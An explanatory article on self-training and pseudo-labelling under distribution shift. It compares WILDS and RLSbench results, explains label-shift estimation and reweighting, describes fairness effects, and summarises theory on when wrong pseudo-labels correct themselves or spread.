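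Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that size. Scores on Camelyon17 vary a lot between training runs, but 20 points is about four standard errors of the WILDS difference, even if that difference comes from only three runs per method. Several differences in experimental design could also contribute to the gap.

The unlabelled patches look like the strongest candidate explanation. In WILDS, they were about 95% normal tissue, while the test patches were half tumour. RLSbench needs labels to set the class proportions, so it can't have used those unlabelled patches in the same way. Its unlabelled and test patches come from the same target distribution, so the two sets have the same class proportions.

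Suppose, for example, that a source-only classifier gets 85% right on both tumour and normal patches. Self-training on mostly normal patches makes it favour "normal", so it now gets 97% of the normal patches right but only 55% of the tumours. On a test set that is half tumour, its accuracy falls by 9 points, from 85% to 76%. On a test set with one tumour in ten, the same classifier's accuracy rises by 7.8 points, to 92.8%. The first test set resembles WILDS, and the second resembles the levels of RLSbench at which tumours are rare in the target. The imbalance doesn't explain Noisy Student's gain on the same WILDS patches, though.

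The WILDS experiments used labelled patches from a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training, whereas RLSbench used source accuracy to decide when to stop. The WILDS procedure should help both FixMatch and the source-only classifier, since it should reject any version of either that fails at another hospital. A baseline chosen for its performance on a new hospital may be harder to beat than one chosen on source patches, so some of RLSbench's 9.3-point gain could reflect a weaker baseline.

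Sagawa and colleagues gave the methods that use unlabelled data a fixed amount of computation, and much of it went to processing the unlabelled images. On Camelyon17, FixMatch therefore passed through the labelled patches only two to five times, depending on the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images, while the source-only classifier passed through them ten times. The RLSbench code sets the length of training by the number of passes through the source data for every method. However, too little training on labelled patches seems an unlikely cause of the loss, since FixMatch scored slightly better than the source-only classifier at the source hospitals.

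Batch-normalising labelled and unlabelled images together, a suspected cause of the losses in WILDS, can't be enough on its own to cause FixMatch's loss on Camelyon. The RLSbench and WILDS code both run the weakly altered target images through the network separately to make the pseudo-labels, then put the labelled source images and the strongly altered target images into one batch. With this same arrangement, FixMatch gained 9.3 points on Camelyon in RLSbench and lost 11.0 in WILDS.

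The WILDS code for Noisy Student normalised labelled and pseudo-labelled images separately, whereas the RLSbench code put them in the same batch. If normalising them together hurts performance, this would help explain why Noisy Student did worse in RLSbench than its WILDS results suggested. This is a guess, because the other differences between the benchmarks also apply to Noisy Student.

No experiment has isolated any of these differences. A fairly easy one would keep RLSbench's code and settings, replace its unlabelled Camelyon patches with the mostly normal ones from WILDS, and test on balanced patches. If FixMatch's gain turned into a loss, the choice of unlabelled patches would be the cause. If the gain remained, the next step would be to vary tuning and training length.

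## When class proportions change

Self-training can lower accuracy when the target has a different mix of classes from the source, even if every class looks the same in both. The mostly normal patches in WILDS are one example of this mismatch. RLSbench varied the class proportions deliberately and tested two ways of correcting for the change.

### How a rare class fills up with wrong labels

Suppose that half of the source patches show tumours, and that the source-only classifier is right 80% of the time on tumours and 80% of the time on normal tissue. At the new hospital only 10% of patches show tumours, and nothing else has changed. On 1,000 patches, the classifier gives these labels:

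| | Labelled "normal" | Labelled "tumour" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Tumour | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All patches | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Overall accuracy is still 80%. But the classifier labels 260 of the 1,000 patches as tumour, and 180 of those pseudo-labels (69%) are wrong, compared with 3% of the "normal" ones. At a hospital with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, 20% of the pseudo-labels in each class would be wrong.

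A confidence threshold removes only some of the wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose it keeps the same share of normal and tumour patches, and accuracy on the patches it keeps rises to 95% for each class. About 32% of the "tumour" labels are still wrong, because normal patches are nine times as common.

Further training can spread the error. If a third of the normal patches stain dark and all 180 false tumours are among them, then 180 of the 300 dark normal patches are labelled "tumour". A network that gives similar images the same answer may follow the majority and label all 300 as tumours. If it also follows the majority on the 100 real tumours, it gets them all right. Training has then corrected 20 mistakes and added 120, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. In the next round, 75% of the "tumour" labels are wrong.

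With balanced classes, the same training would have raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, because it would have corrected 100 misclassified tumours while getting only 67 more dark normal patches wrong.

The surplus of "normal" pseudo-labels has the opposite effect, biasing the classifier towards the answer that is usually right at this hospital. Which effect is stronger depends on which examples are mislabelled. AdaMatch's distribution alignment would counteract this helpful bias by pushing the share of "tumour" predictions back towards the source's 50%. At that share there would be 500 "tumour" predictions, and at least 400 would be wrong because there are only 100 real tumours.

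### What happened as the shift grew

RLSbench makes the change more severe by lowering the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ from 10 to 3, 1 and 0.5. For two classes that were originally equally common, $\alpha=10$ typically gives shares between about 35% and 65%, and the chance that either class falls below 10% is 0.2%. At $\alpha=0.5$ that chance is about 62%, so a split as uneven as the 90/10 example would not be unusual.

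Garg and colleagues found that values of 10 and 3 made little difference to the adaptation methods. At 1 and 0.5, the methods' accuracy dropped relative to the source-only classifier, and at the severe end most of them fell below it. Noisy Student was the exception on images. Pseudo-Label and CDANN were also less sensitive on online comments, though they had shown little gain over the source-only classifier there to begin with.

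Nobody has tested why Noisy Student held up. Its fixed pseudo-labels may have helped, since a growing bias towards one class can't feed back into them until the next round.

### Resampling by pseudo-label

The first correction changes the data that the network trains on.

1. Resample the labelled source data so that all classes are equally common.
2. Before each pass through the data, label the target images with the current classifier.
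3. Sample target images so that all pseudo-labels are equally common, repeating images where a class has too few.
4. Train for one pass on the two balanced sets with FixMatch or another adaptation method, then return to step 2.

Ideally, both sets would have the same true class proportions, leaving the method to deal only with changes in how the classes look. But the target labels are guesses, so balancing them doesn't guarantee this. In the example, a balanced sample of 1,000 patches contains 500 labelled "tumour", of which 346 are normal tissue. Real tumours make up 17% of the sample, up from 10%, while the share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 36%.

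Resampling therefore gives the rare class more influence but also increases label errors. The increase is smaller with a better classifier. If the classifier were right 95% of the time on each class, tumours would make up 34% of the balanced sample, and 16% of the labels would be wrong.

### Estimating the new proportions

The second correction adjusts the trained classifier's outputs without changing how it is trained. It needs an estimate of how common each class is in the target data. Counting pseudo-labels would give 26% tumours in the example, when the true figure is 10%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct the count using the classifier's known error rates, an idea from 1960s epidemiology.

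Write $p$ for source probabilities, $q$ for target probabilities and $\hat y$ for the predicted class. Label shift means that $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. The prediction depends only on the image, which means that the error rates carry over too: $q(\hat y\mid y)=p(\hat y\mid y)$. A classifier that calls 20% of normal source patches tumours will do the same at the new hospital. Adding up over the true classes gives

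$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,q(y=j),\qquad C_{ij}=p(\hat y=i\mid y=j).$$

The confusion matrix $C$ comes from held-out labelled source data, and the predicted proportions $\tilde q$ come from counting predictions on unlabelled target data. Only the true proportions $q(y)$ are unknown. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) writes the solution as $q=C^{-1}\tilde q$.

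In the example, let $t$ be the true share of tumours:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.74\\0.26\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1-t\\t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row says that $0.26=0.2(1-t)+0.8t$, so $t=0.06/0.6=0.1$. This recovers the 90/10 split without a single target label.

Reweighting then multiplies each class probability $f_j$ by the ratio of new to old proportions and rescales:

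$$f'_j=\frac{w_jf_j}{\sum_k w_kf_k},\qquad w_j=\frac{q(y=j)}{p(y=j)}.$$

The weights are $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for tumour and $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for normal. A patch with an 80% probability of tumour gets $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ for tumour and $0.2\times1.8=0.36$ for normal. After rescaling, its probability of tumour is 31%, so its predicted class changes to normal. A patch with an original probability of 95% drops to 68% and is still classified as tumour. The original probability must exceed 90% for the predicted class to remain tumour.

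### When the estimate fails

Lipton and colleagues state three conditions for the estimate. Each class must look the same in source and target, every target class must occur in the source, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions carry some information about every class. (The reweighting step does need calibrated probabilities, since it treats an 80% as an 80%.)

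But a poor classifier makes the estimate noisier. In the example, the final step divides by 0.6, so a one-point error in the share of "tumour" predictions becomes a 1.7-point error in the estimate. If the classifier were right only 55% of the time on each class, the divisor would be 0.1 and the error would be ten points.

Relaxed label shift breaks the first condition. Suppose the new hospital's stain lowers accuracy on normal tissue from 80% to 70%. The classifier now labels 35% of the patches as tumours, but the source confusion matrix still has the old accuracy of 80%. The estimated proportion of tumours is $(0.35-0.2)/0.6=25\%$, although the true proportion is still 10%. If the stain instead raised accuracy on normal tissue to 90%, the estimate would be −5%.

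Predictions on unlabelled data are not enough to identify which kind of change has occurred. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that labels about 0.1% of patients positive for months, then 5% in January. Under label shift, this jump means an outbreak, but a new X-ray machine could conceivably produce the same jump without any extra cases.

Several variants are meant to make the estimate more stable. RLLS, which Garg and colleagues used by default, rules out negative proportions and penalises large departures from the source proportions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a confusion matrix built from predicted probabilities instead of hard labels, and an alternative that finds the proportions under which the unlabelled data are most likely. In RLSbench, averaging the classifier's predictions was competitive at some levels of shift. Adapted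 classifiers also gave better estimates than source-only ones on images and tabular data, but not on text.

### What the corrections achieved

These are average target accuracies on RLSbench's eleven image datasets, pooled over all five levels of change.

| Method | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9% | 69.0% | – | – |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
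| CDANN | 71.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| Noisy Student | 69.7% | 69.6% | 69.5% | 69.6% |

FixMatch improves by 0.7 points, and reweighting alone achieves this gain. Noisy Student gets very slightly worse. The averages understate the benefit under severe shifts because they include shift levels with almost nothing to correct. Garg and colleagues report that the two corrections together often added 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point otherwise.

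Reweighting barely changed the average source-only accuracy. It raised accuracy on eight of the eleven datasets but lowered it on DomainNet (by 2.3 points), Officehome (1.5) and VisDA (1.3). Those are the three datasets where the whole style of the pictures changes, so the source confusion matrix is least likely to apply. FixMatch with reweighting gained half a point on VisDA and lost about half a point each on DomainNet and Officehome.

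On the satellite images of FMoW, resampling was the problem.

| FMoW | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 69.0% | 70.3% | – | – |
| FixMatch | 68.4% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Noisy Student | 68.9% | 69.8% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

FMoW has many categories of very unequal size, so balancing them by pseudo-label probably means repeatedly using a few images from the rare categories, many of them with wrong labels. The reweighted source-only classifier, which used no self-training, has the best score in the table.

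The pattern is nearly the same for text and tables. On the online comments, reweighting raised the source-only classifier from 86.8% to 89.1%, while Pseudo-Label alone reached only 87.4%. Pseudo-Label with reweighting scored 89.3%. On the census records, reweighting added 2.6 points to the source-only classifier, compared with 0.9 from Pseudo-Label. On the hospital records, reweighting added 1.4 points, while Pseudo-Label lowered accuracy slightly. When class proportions may have changed, reweighting is therefore worth trying before self-training, if only because it requires no retraining.

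Resampling without reweighting can also hurt performance when class proportions change severely. Garg and colleagues reran some Officehome experiments with smaller batches. These results are for a shift from product pictures to ordinary photographs, and they include SENTRY, which has built-in pseudo-label balancing.

| Dirichlet parameter | FixMatch | FixMatch with resampling | SENTRY |
|---|---|---|---|
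| Original proportions | 71.4% | 74.7% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| 0.5 | 75.5% | 70.4% | 65.3% |

As the shift in class proportions grows, both methods that balance the target go from ahead of plain FixMatch to behind it. One plausible reason is that they train the network to predict all classes equally often, which is wrong when a few classes dominate the target. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the change in their scores, because a different mix of classes also changes how hard the test is. The most severe rows may be based on few images. In the runs where product pictures were also the target, SENTRY's scores of 83.3% and 87.5% would fit test sets of only six and eight images.

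### Building the correction into training

Other methods use estimated class proportions to choose pseudo-labels. *Unsupervised Adaptation from FDG to PSMA PET/CT for 3D Lesion Detection* (2026) adapts a detector to scans made with a different radioactive tracer. In each round, it runs the detector on the target scans, updates the estimated proportions, uses them to select pseudo-labels, and trains the detector on those labels. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* instead estimates the proportions in a separate first step, so the estimate doesn't depend on pseudo-labels that are already biased towards the labelled data's proportions.

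Takahashi (2022), in the theoretical analysis *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, suggests adjusting the classifier itself. The analysis considers two round clouds of points and a linear classifier that retrains repeatedly on its own labels. The classifier's weights set the direction of the boundary, and a bias term shifts it. When one class is rarer, the best boundary lies closer to that class's cloud. But over many rounds, the weights can grow large relative to the bias, which moves the boundary back towards the midpoint.

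Self-training still beat training only on labelled points, but it did much worse than training on true labels. Takahashi closed most of that gap by keeping the bias at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard pseudo-labels. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and its results matched simulations.

### Gains that differ between classes and groups

Reweighting can raise overall accuracy while making the classifier worse on one class. Suppose the classifier in the 90/10 example gave every prediction a probability of exactly 80%. Reweighting would change all its "tumour" predictions to "normal". Accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, but the classifier would no longer detect any tumours.

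Self-training can also favour some classes over others when the proportions are equal and nothing has shifted. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measure this with a benefit ratio for each class or group:

$$\mathrm{BR}=\frac{a_{\text{semi}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}}-a_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The ratio compares the accuracies of a semi-supervised model, a model trained only on the labelled examples, and a model trained with true labels for every example. If these are 75%, 60% and 90%, the unlabelled data raised accuracy by 15 points where true labels would have raised it by 30, so the ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means that the unlabelled data lowered the group's accuracy.

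Zhu and colleagues explain this by the quality of the pseudo-labels. A group that the first model classifies well gets mostly correct pseudo-labels and benefits from the extra examples, while a group it classifies badly gets more wrong ones. They derive an upper bound on the error after one round of pseudo-labelling, in which the benefit ratio is approximately $1-\bar\eta/\Delta$, where $\bar\eta$ is the group's rate of wrong pseudo-labels and $\Delta$ is the improvement the extra examples would bring if all labels were correct. The ratio is negative when $\bar\eta$ exceeds $\Delta$.

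One study tested MixMatch, UDA and MixText, three relatives of FixMatch that also train for consistent predictions. On CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half of the classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

In another experiment, the models classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Zhu and colleagues split the comments into eight groups by whether they were toxic and which of four racial groups they mentioned.

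| Training data | Groups with a negative ratio | Lowest ratio | Standard deviation across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | −13.8% | 19.3 |
| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 2 of 8 | −11.3% | 17.3 |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | −7.4% | 15.3 |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 3.9% | 7.6 |

Without balancing, the unlabelled data made the model worse at recognising harmless comments that mention Black or Latino people. Balancing reduced the differences between groups, but every group benefited only when there were twice as many labels. Balancing used known group membership, which is rarely available for unlabelled data.

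In *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution*, Islam, Hasan and Rahman (2026) report a result that seems to contradict this pattern. They sorted apps into four kinds of malware and a harmless class, and they report F1 for a support vector machine with 5% of the data labelled. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score.

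| Class | Labelled data only | With pseudo-labels | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adware | 12.5 | 26.3 | 13.8 | 16% |
| Banking malware | 36.5 | 44.3 | 7.8 | 12% |
| Riskware | 53.7 | 57.7 | 3.9 | 8% |
| Harmless apps | 62.8 | 63.6 | 0.8 | 2% |
| SMS malware | 70.7 | 76.3 | 5.6 | 19% |

The weakest class gained the most points, but the strongest class gained the largest share of its possible improvement. Part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues therefore comes from the choice of measure, although adware did well on both. Islam and colleagues chose this classifier and label share for the breakdown because the overall gain was largest there. With a random forest and 1% of the labels, pseudo-labelling lowered overall accuracy by 3.1 points.

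Balancing pseudo-labels can help a disadvantaged group, depending on who is in the unlabelled data. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) started from a gender classifier that was right for 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women on a test set of mostly East Asian faces. They then trained it with FixMatch on unlabelled faces, with and without equalising the numbers of "male" and "female" pseudo-labels.

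| Unlabelled faces | Pseudo-labels balanced? | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven racial groups, both genders | No | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| Seven racial groups, both genders | Yes | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| East Asian women only | No | 88.0% | 74.6% | 81.3% |
| East Asian women only | Yes | 90.3% | 44.1% | 71.6% |

On the mixed set, balancing raised accuracy for women by 23 points and lowered it for men by 15. On the women-only set, balancing forced half of the pseudo-labels to be "male", all of them wrong. But with FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch that sets a separate threshold for each class, balancing improved accuracy even on the women-only set, from 56.0% to 71.9%.

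Adding more examples from a minority group has a similar limit. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) trained strong students on labels from weaker teachers. A larger minority share in the unlabelled data increased the student's gain over the teacher when the teacher had learned from balanced groups, but reduced it when the teacher relied on a spurious feature. A likely reason for the reduction is that such a teacher mislabels minority examples most often, so adding more of them tends to add wrong labels.

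## When wrong pseudo-labels correct themselves and when they spread

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if its predictions differ from the teacher's, mostly where the teacher is wrong. Because the student sees no true labels from the target, these corrections can only come from the structure of the unlabelled data. Theorists have found several kinds of structure that are sufficient, and some of the same work shows how self-training makes the classifier worse without them.

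### Outvoting the mistakes

This example uses ten patches from the new hospital. A line joins two patches if slight alterations can make them look the same. The letter in brackets is the teacher's pseudo-label, n for normal and t for tumour.

```
Normal tissue:  A(n) -- B(n) -- C(n) -- D(n) -- E(t) -- F(t)

Tumour:         G(t) -- H(t) -- I(t) -- J(n)
```

The teacher mislabels E, F and J. Suppose the student must give linked patches the same label and otherwise matches the teacher's labels as often as possible. Labelling the whole top row "normal" contradicts two pseudo-labels, while labelling it "tumour" contradicts four, so the student labels it "normal". It labels the bottom row "tumour" for the same reason. Its labels now differ from the teacher's only on E, F and J, so it corrects all three errors.

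The result depends on the links.

| Missing link | Student's mistakes | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| D–E | E, F | 8 |
| C–D | D, E, F | 7 |

Nothing contradicts the two wrong labels if D and E are not linked. If C and D are not linked, the two wrong labels outvote the correct label on D, and the error spreads.

Real training only discourages inconsistency and doesn't forbid it. In the chain, a student could keep both mistakes at the cost of one inconsistent link, D–E. If E and F each had links to all of A, B, C and D, keeping the mistakes would break eight links. Mistakes therefore need many correct neighbours, not just one. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call this property expansion. Within each class $i$, every sufficiently small set of examples $V$ must have a neighbourhood $\mathcal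 N(V)$ at least $c$ times its size:

$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\},$$

where $P_i$ measures the share of class $i$ that a set contains. Their guarantee needs $c$ above 3 and wrong pseudo-labels on less than a third of every class. It also needs the classes to be separate, so that only a small share $\mu$ of examples have an altered version that belongs to another class. A student trained to fit the pseudo-labels and to be consistent then satisfies

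$$\text{student error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With a teacher error of 10%, $c=6$ and $\mu=0.5\%$, the student's error is at most 5.2%. At $c=3$ the first factor reaches 1, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Stronger augmentation raises $c$ by enlarging the neighbourhoods, which is consistent with its importance in FixMatch and Noisy Student. But augmentation strong enough to blur the distinction between classes also raises $\mu$.

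A low error rate in each class isn't enough for the guarantee to apply. In the earlier example with 90% normal patches, the source-only classifier mislabelled 20% of each class, well under a third. But all 180 normal patches mislabelled as tumour were among 300 dark normal patches. If dark patches resemble only each other, the neighbourhood of those mistakes is at most 1.7 times their size, which is too small for the guarantee.

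Expansion is a property of the full distribution, and the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore tested it on images from BigGAN, a network that can generate an unlimited number of them. Their classifier sorted the images into ten broad classes with 93.7% accuracy. For 20% of the images they tried, a search found a very similar image that the classifier got wrong. Misclassified images made up 6.3% of the total, so their neighbourhood was about three times as large. After self-training with consistency, accuracy rose to 95.7%. The new classifier got about two thirds of the misclassified neighbours right, more often when they were close to a correctly classified image. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the experiment had no distribution shift. It also measured the neighbourhood of the mistakes as a whole, whereas the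 theorem requires every small subset to expand.

They also tested six distribution shifts. In this table, "consistency" means that a classifier gives the same answer after tiny pixel changes chosen to be as disruptive as possible.

| Source → target | Source-only | Fixed pseudo-labels | With consistency | Entropy and consistency, no pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 20.6% |
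| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 28.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 83.6% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real ones | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 42.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.6% |

Fixed pseudo-labels improved on the source-only classifier on every pair, and adding consistency increased each gain. The last column shows the results of replacing pseudo-labels with entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions. It scored below the source-only classifier on five of the six pairs. The gains are probably overstated, since the team used labelled target images to tune the methods and decide when to stop training, and most figures come from a single run.

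The theorem assumes a fixed teacher, which the successful columns also have. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) makes the same assumption and describes evolving teachers as still hard to analyse. Evolving teachers can also do worse in practice. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) reports a detection score of 46.2% with a frozen teacher and 44.0% with one that follows the student at every step.

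### Labels that travel between subgroups

The bound of Wei and colleagues depends on the teacher's error on the target, which may be large. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) shows that the student can learn the right labels even if the teacher is wrong about the entire target. The paper pairs each subgroup in the source with one in the target, such as poodles with Labradors, and assumes that every pair forms a single well-connected region. The student copies the teacher only on source images, but its predictions have to be consistent on both source and target images. If A, B and C in the graph are source patches and D, E and F are target patches, the student doesn't train on the wrong pseudo-labels on E and F, and the label "normal" spreads to them along the chain from A, B and C.

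The guarantee is

$$\text{target error}\le\max\!\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\right)\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much more often the teacher gives the right label than any particular wrong one on each source subgroup. No subgroup may be more than $r$ times as common in the target as in the source. With $c=2$, $r=2$ and $\gamma=0.6$, the bound is 8% if $\mu$ is 0.1%, but a useless 80% if $\mu$ is 1%. The theorem explains how labels can reach new subgroups, but we can't use it to predict accuracy on real images.

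Cai and colleagues tested the idea on Entity30, where the target contains different subtypes of each class. FixMatch with distribution alignment raised target accuracy from 56.7% to 72.6%, while DANN reached 61.0%. RLSbench found almost no gain for FixMatch on the same dataset. The experiments differ in several ways, but the starting network is a plausible reason for the disagreement. Cai and colleagues started every network in their comparison from SwAV, a contrastive pretraining method they chose because it tends to give related subgroups similar features. For example, songbirds and penguins may have several links in feature space even if they have none in pixel space.

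*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) still relies on expansion to argue that pseudo-labels for rare classes are worth keeping despite their noise.

### Many small steps instead of one jump

When source and target are too far apart to have any links, intermediate data may supply them. Suppose that, on some scale of darkness, one hospital's normal patches start at 4 and its tumour patches at 6, and the classifier's cut-off is 5. The hospital's stain then gets darker, adding 0.5 a year to both. After four years, normal patches are at 6 and tumour patches at 8, so the old cut-off labels everything "tumour", and self-training on these patches has no "normal" labels to learn from.

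The same method works with unlabelled patches from every year. In the first year the patches are at 4.5 and 6.5, so the cut-off of 5 still labels them all correctly. A new classifier trained on those labels moves the cut-off to 5.5. The next year's patches are at 5 and 7, and the cut-off moves to 6. By the fourth year the cut-off has reached 7, midway between the classes. Each step succeeds because the patches move by less than the margin, the distance of 1 between the cut-off and the nearest patch.

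Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers that make some mistakes. With unlimited unlabelled data, one stage gives

$$L_{\text{new}}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}}+\alpha^*,$$

where $L$ is a loss at least as large as the error rate, $\rho$ is the furthest that any example moves, $1/R$ is the margin, and $\alpha^*$ is the loss of the best classifier for the new data. Class proportions must stay the same, and $\rho$ must be smaller than the margin.

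Over $T$ stages the starting loss grows by a factor of at most $\beta^{T+1}$, with $\beta=2/(1-\rho R)$. If each shift is a quarter of the margin, $\beta$ is about 2.7, and a starting loss of 0.1% could become 5% after three stages and 36% after five. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two stages. Self-training directly from source to target has no such bound. In another of their cases, a source-only classifier that is perfect on the source gets everything wrong two stages later, and self-training on the target doesn't help.

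The experiments used two image datasets. One consists of handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. The other, Portraits, contains photographs of high-school seniors, which a network classifies by gender. In Portraits, the source photographs date from roughly 1905 to 1935 and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
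|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two rows use the same images, so on Portraits their order alone was worth 4.9 points.

Intermediate data helps only if individual examples change gradually. In one experiment, mixtures of upright digits and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees replaced the intermediate digits, and the rotated share rose by 5 percentage points at a time. The dataset as a whole changed slowly, but no digit had an intermediate rotation. Gradual self-training then scored 33.5%, no better than adapting directly to the final rotation.

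Self-training also needs regularisation, a restriction on the model that keeps it from just scaling up its old answers. Without it, the decision boundary can stay where it is, because a classifier already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly. Removing dropout and batch normalisation cut accuracy on the rotated digits from 83.8% to 45.8%, and more data didn't close the gap. Soft labels, which a student can match without changing, gave 44.1%. Noisy Student's added noise reduces that problem.

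### Shape and colour

A spurious feature is a harder case because the source-only classifier's mistakes are all in the same direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can still make the classifier stop using the feature.

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from shape, which determines the label, and colour, which matched the label in the source but is random in the target. The sign of the total is its answer and the size is its confidence. Chen and colleagues minimise the average of $e^{-|\text{score}|}$, which falls as the classifier becomes more confident. They show that this is equivalent to Pseudo-Label with new labels after every update. For an image whose shape correctly points to a positive score, the two possible colours give:

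| Shape adds | Colour adds | Scores | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1 | 3 and 1 | 0.209 |
| 2 | ±0.8 | 2.8 and 1.2 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 | ±0.8 | 1.3 and −0.3 | 0.507 |
| 0.5 | ±1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.415 |
| 0.5 | ±1.2 | 1.7 and −0.7 | 0.340 |

When shape adds 2, reducing colour's influence from 1 to 0.8 lowers the loss. The two scores change by the same amount, but the loss is more sensitive to the smaller one, so it falls by 0.067 for the image with the unhelpful colour and rises by only 0.011 for the other. When shape adds only 0.5, colour decides the answer and the classifier is wrong on half of these images, but the loss still falls as colour gains influence.

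The error can then spread to images that were previously labelled correctly. If shape contributes 1.1 to an image's score, a colour contribution of 1 can't change the answer. Once the colour contribution has grown to 1.2, it changes the answer half the time.

Training averages this pull over all the images, so the outcome depends on how many of them the classifier already decides by shape. In the theorem, the spurious feature has a bell-shaped distribution instead of two values. Chen and colleagues show that if this feature moves the score with a standard deviation of 1, an image pulls the spurious weight down when the real signal adds at least about 2.5 to the score. A smaller signal may also be enough.

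The full theorem assumes that the real signal forms smooth, well-separated clusters in the target domain. It also assumes that the starting classifier is fairly accurate on the target and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature. Under these assumptions, self-training reduces the spurious weight below any chosen $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Self-training can fail without these conditions even when average confidence is high. Chen and colleagues describe a case where the model classifies most images correctly and with extremely high confidence, but a few images lie close to the decision boundary. The confident predictions have almost no loss left, so they hardly affect training, and the few uncertain ones increase the weight on the spurious feature. Smooth clusters prevent this because they leave enough images at moderate confidence.

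The experiments used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the coloured digits, colour matched the label with the stated probability in the source and was random in the target. In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise gender, and hair colour matched gender only in the source.

| Task | Source-only | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 81% | 88% |
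| Digits in two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Digits in ten classes, colour match 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Digits in ten classes, colour match 97% | 72% | 67% |

Raising the correlation in the source data by two points turned a 9-point gain from self-training into a 5-point loss. Even where self-training helped, it introduced some errors. On the two-class digits, it corrected the predictions for 349 of 10,000 test images and made 86 correct predictions wrong.

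### A weak teacher and a different mix of groups

With large pretrained networks, the same question now arises in practice when a strong student learns from a weaker teacher's pseudo-labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyses this setting for a regression problem with a majority and a minority group. The minority makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the labelled data and $\eta_u$ of the unlabelled data.

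If teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, the student's extra error from group imbalance is proportional to

$$(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2.$$

If the minority group makes up 40% of the labelled data, a 10% share in the unlabelled data therefore produces nine times as much extra error as a 30% share. The teacher's predictions are most reliable for the group mix it learned from, roughly as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data. A student with enough unlabelled data improves on its teacher when the shares match, but if they differ and the groups are distinct enough, it can end up worse even with unlimited unlabelled data.

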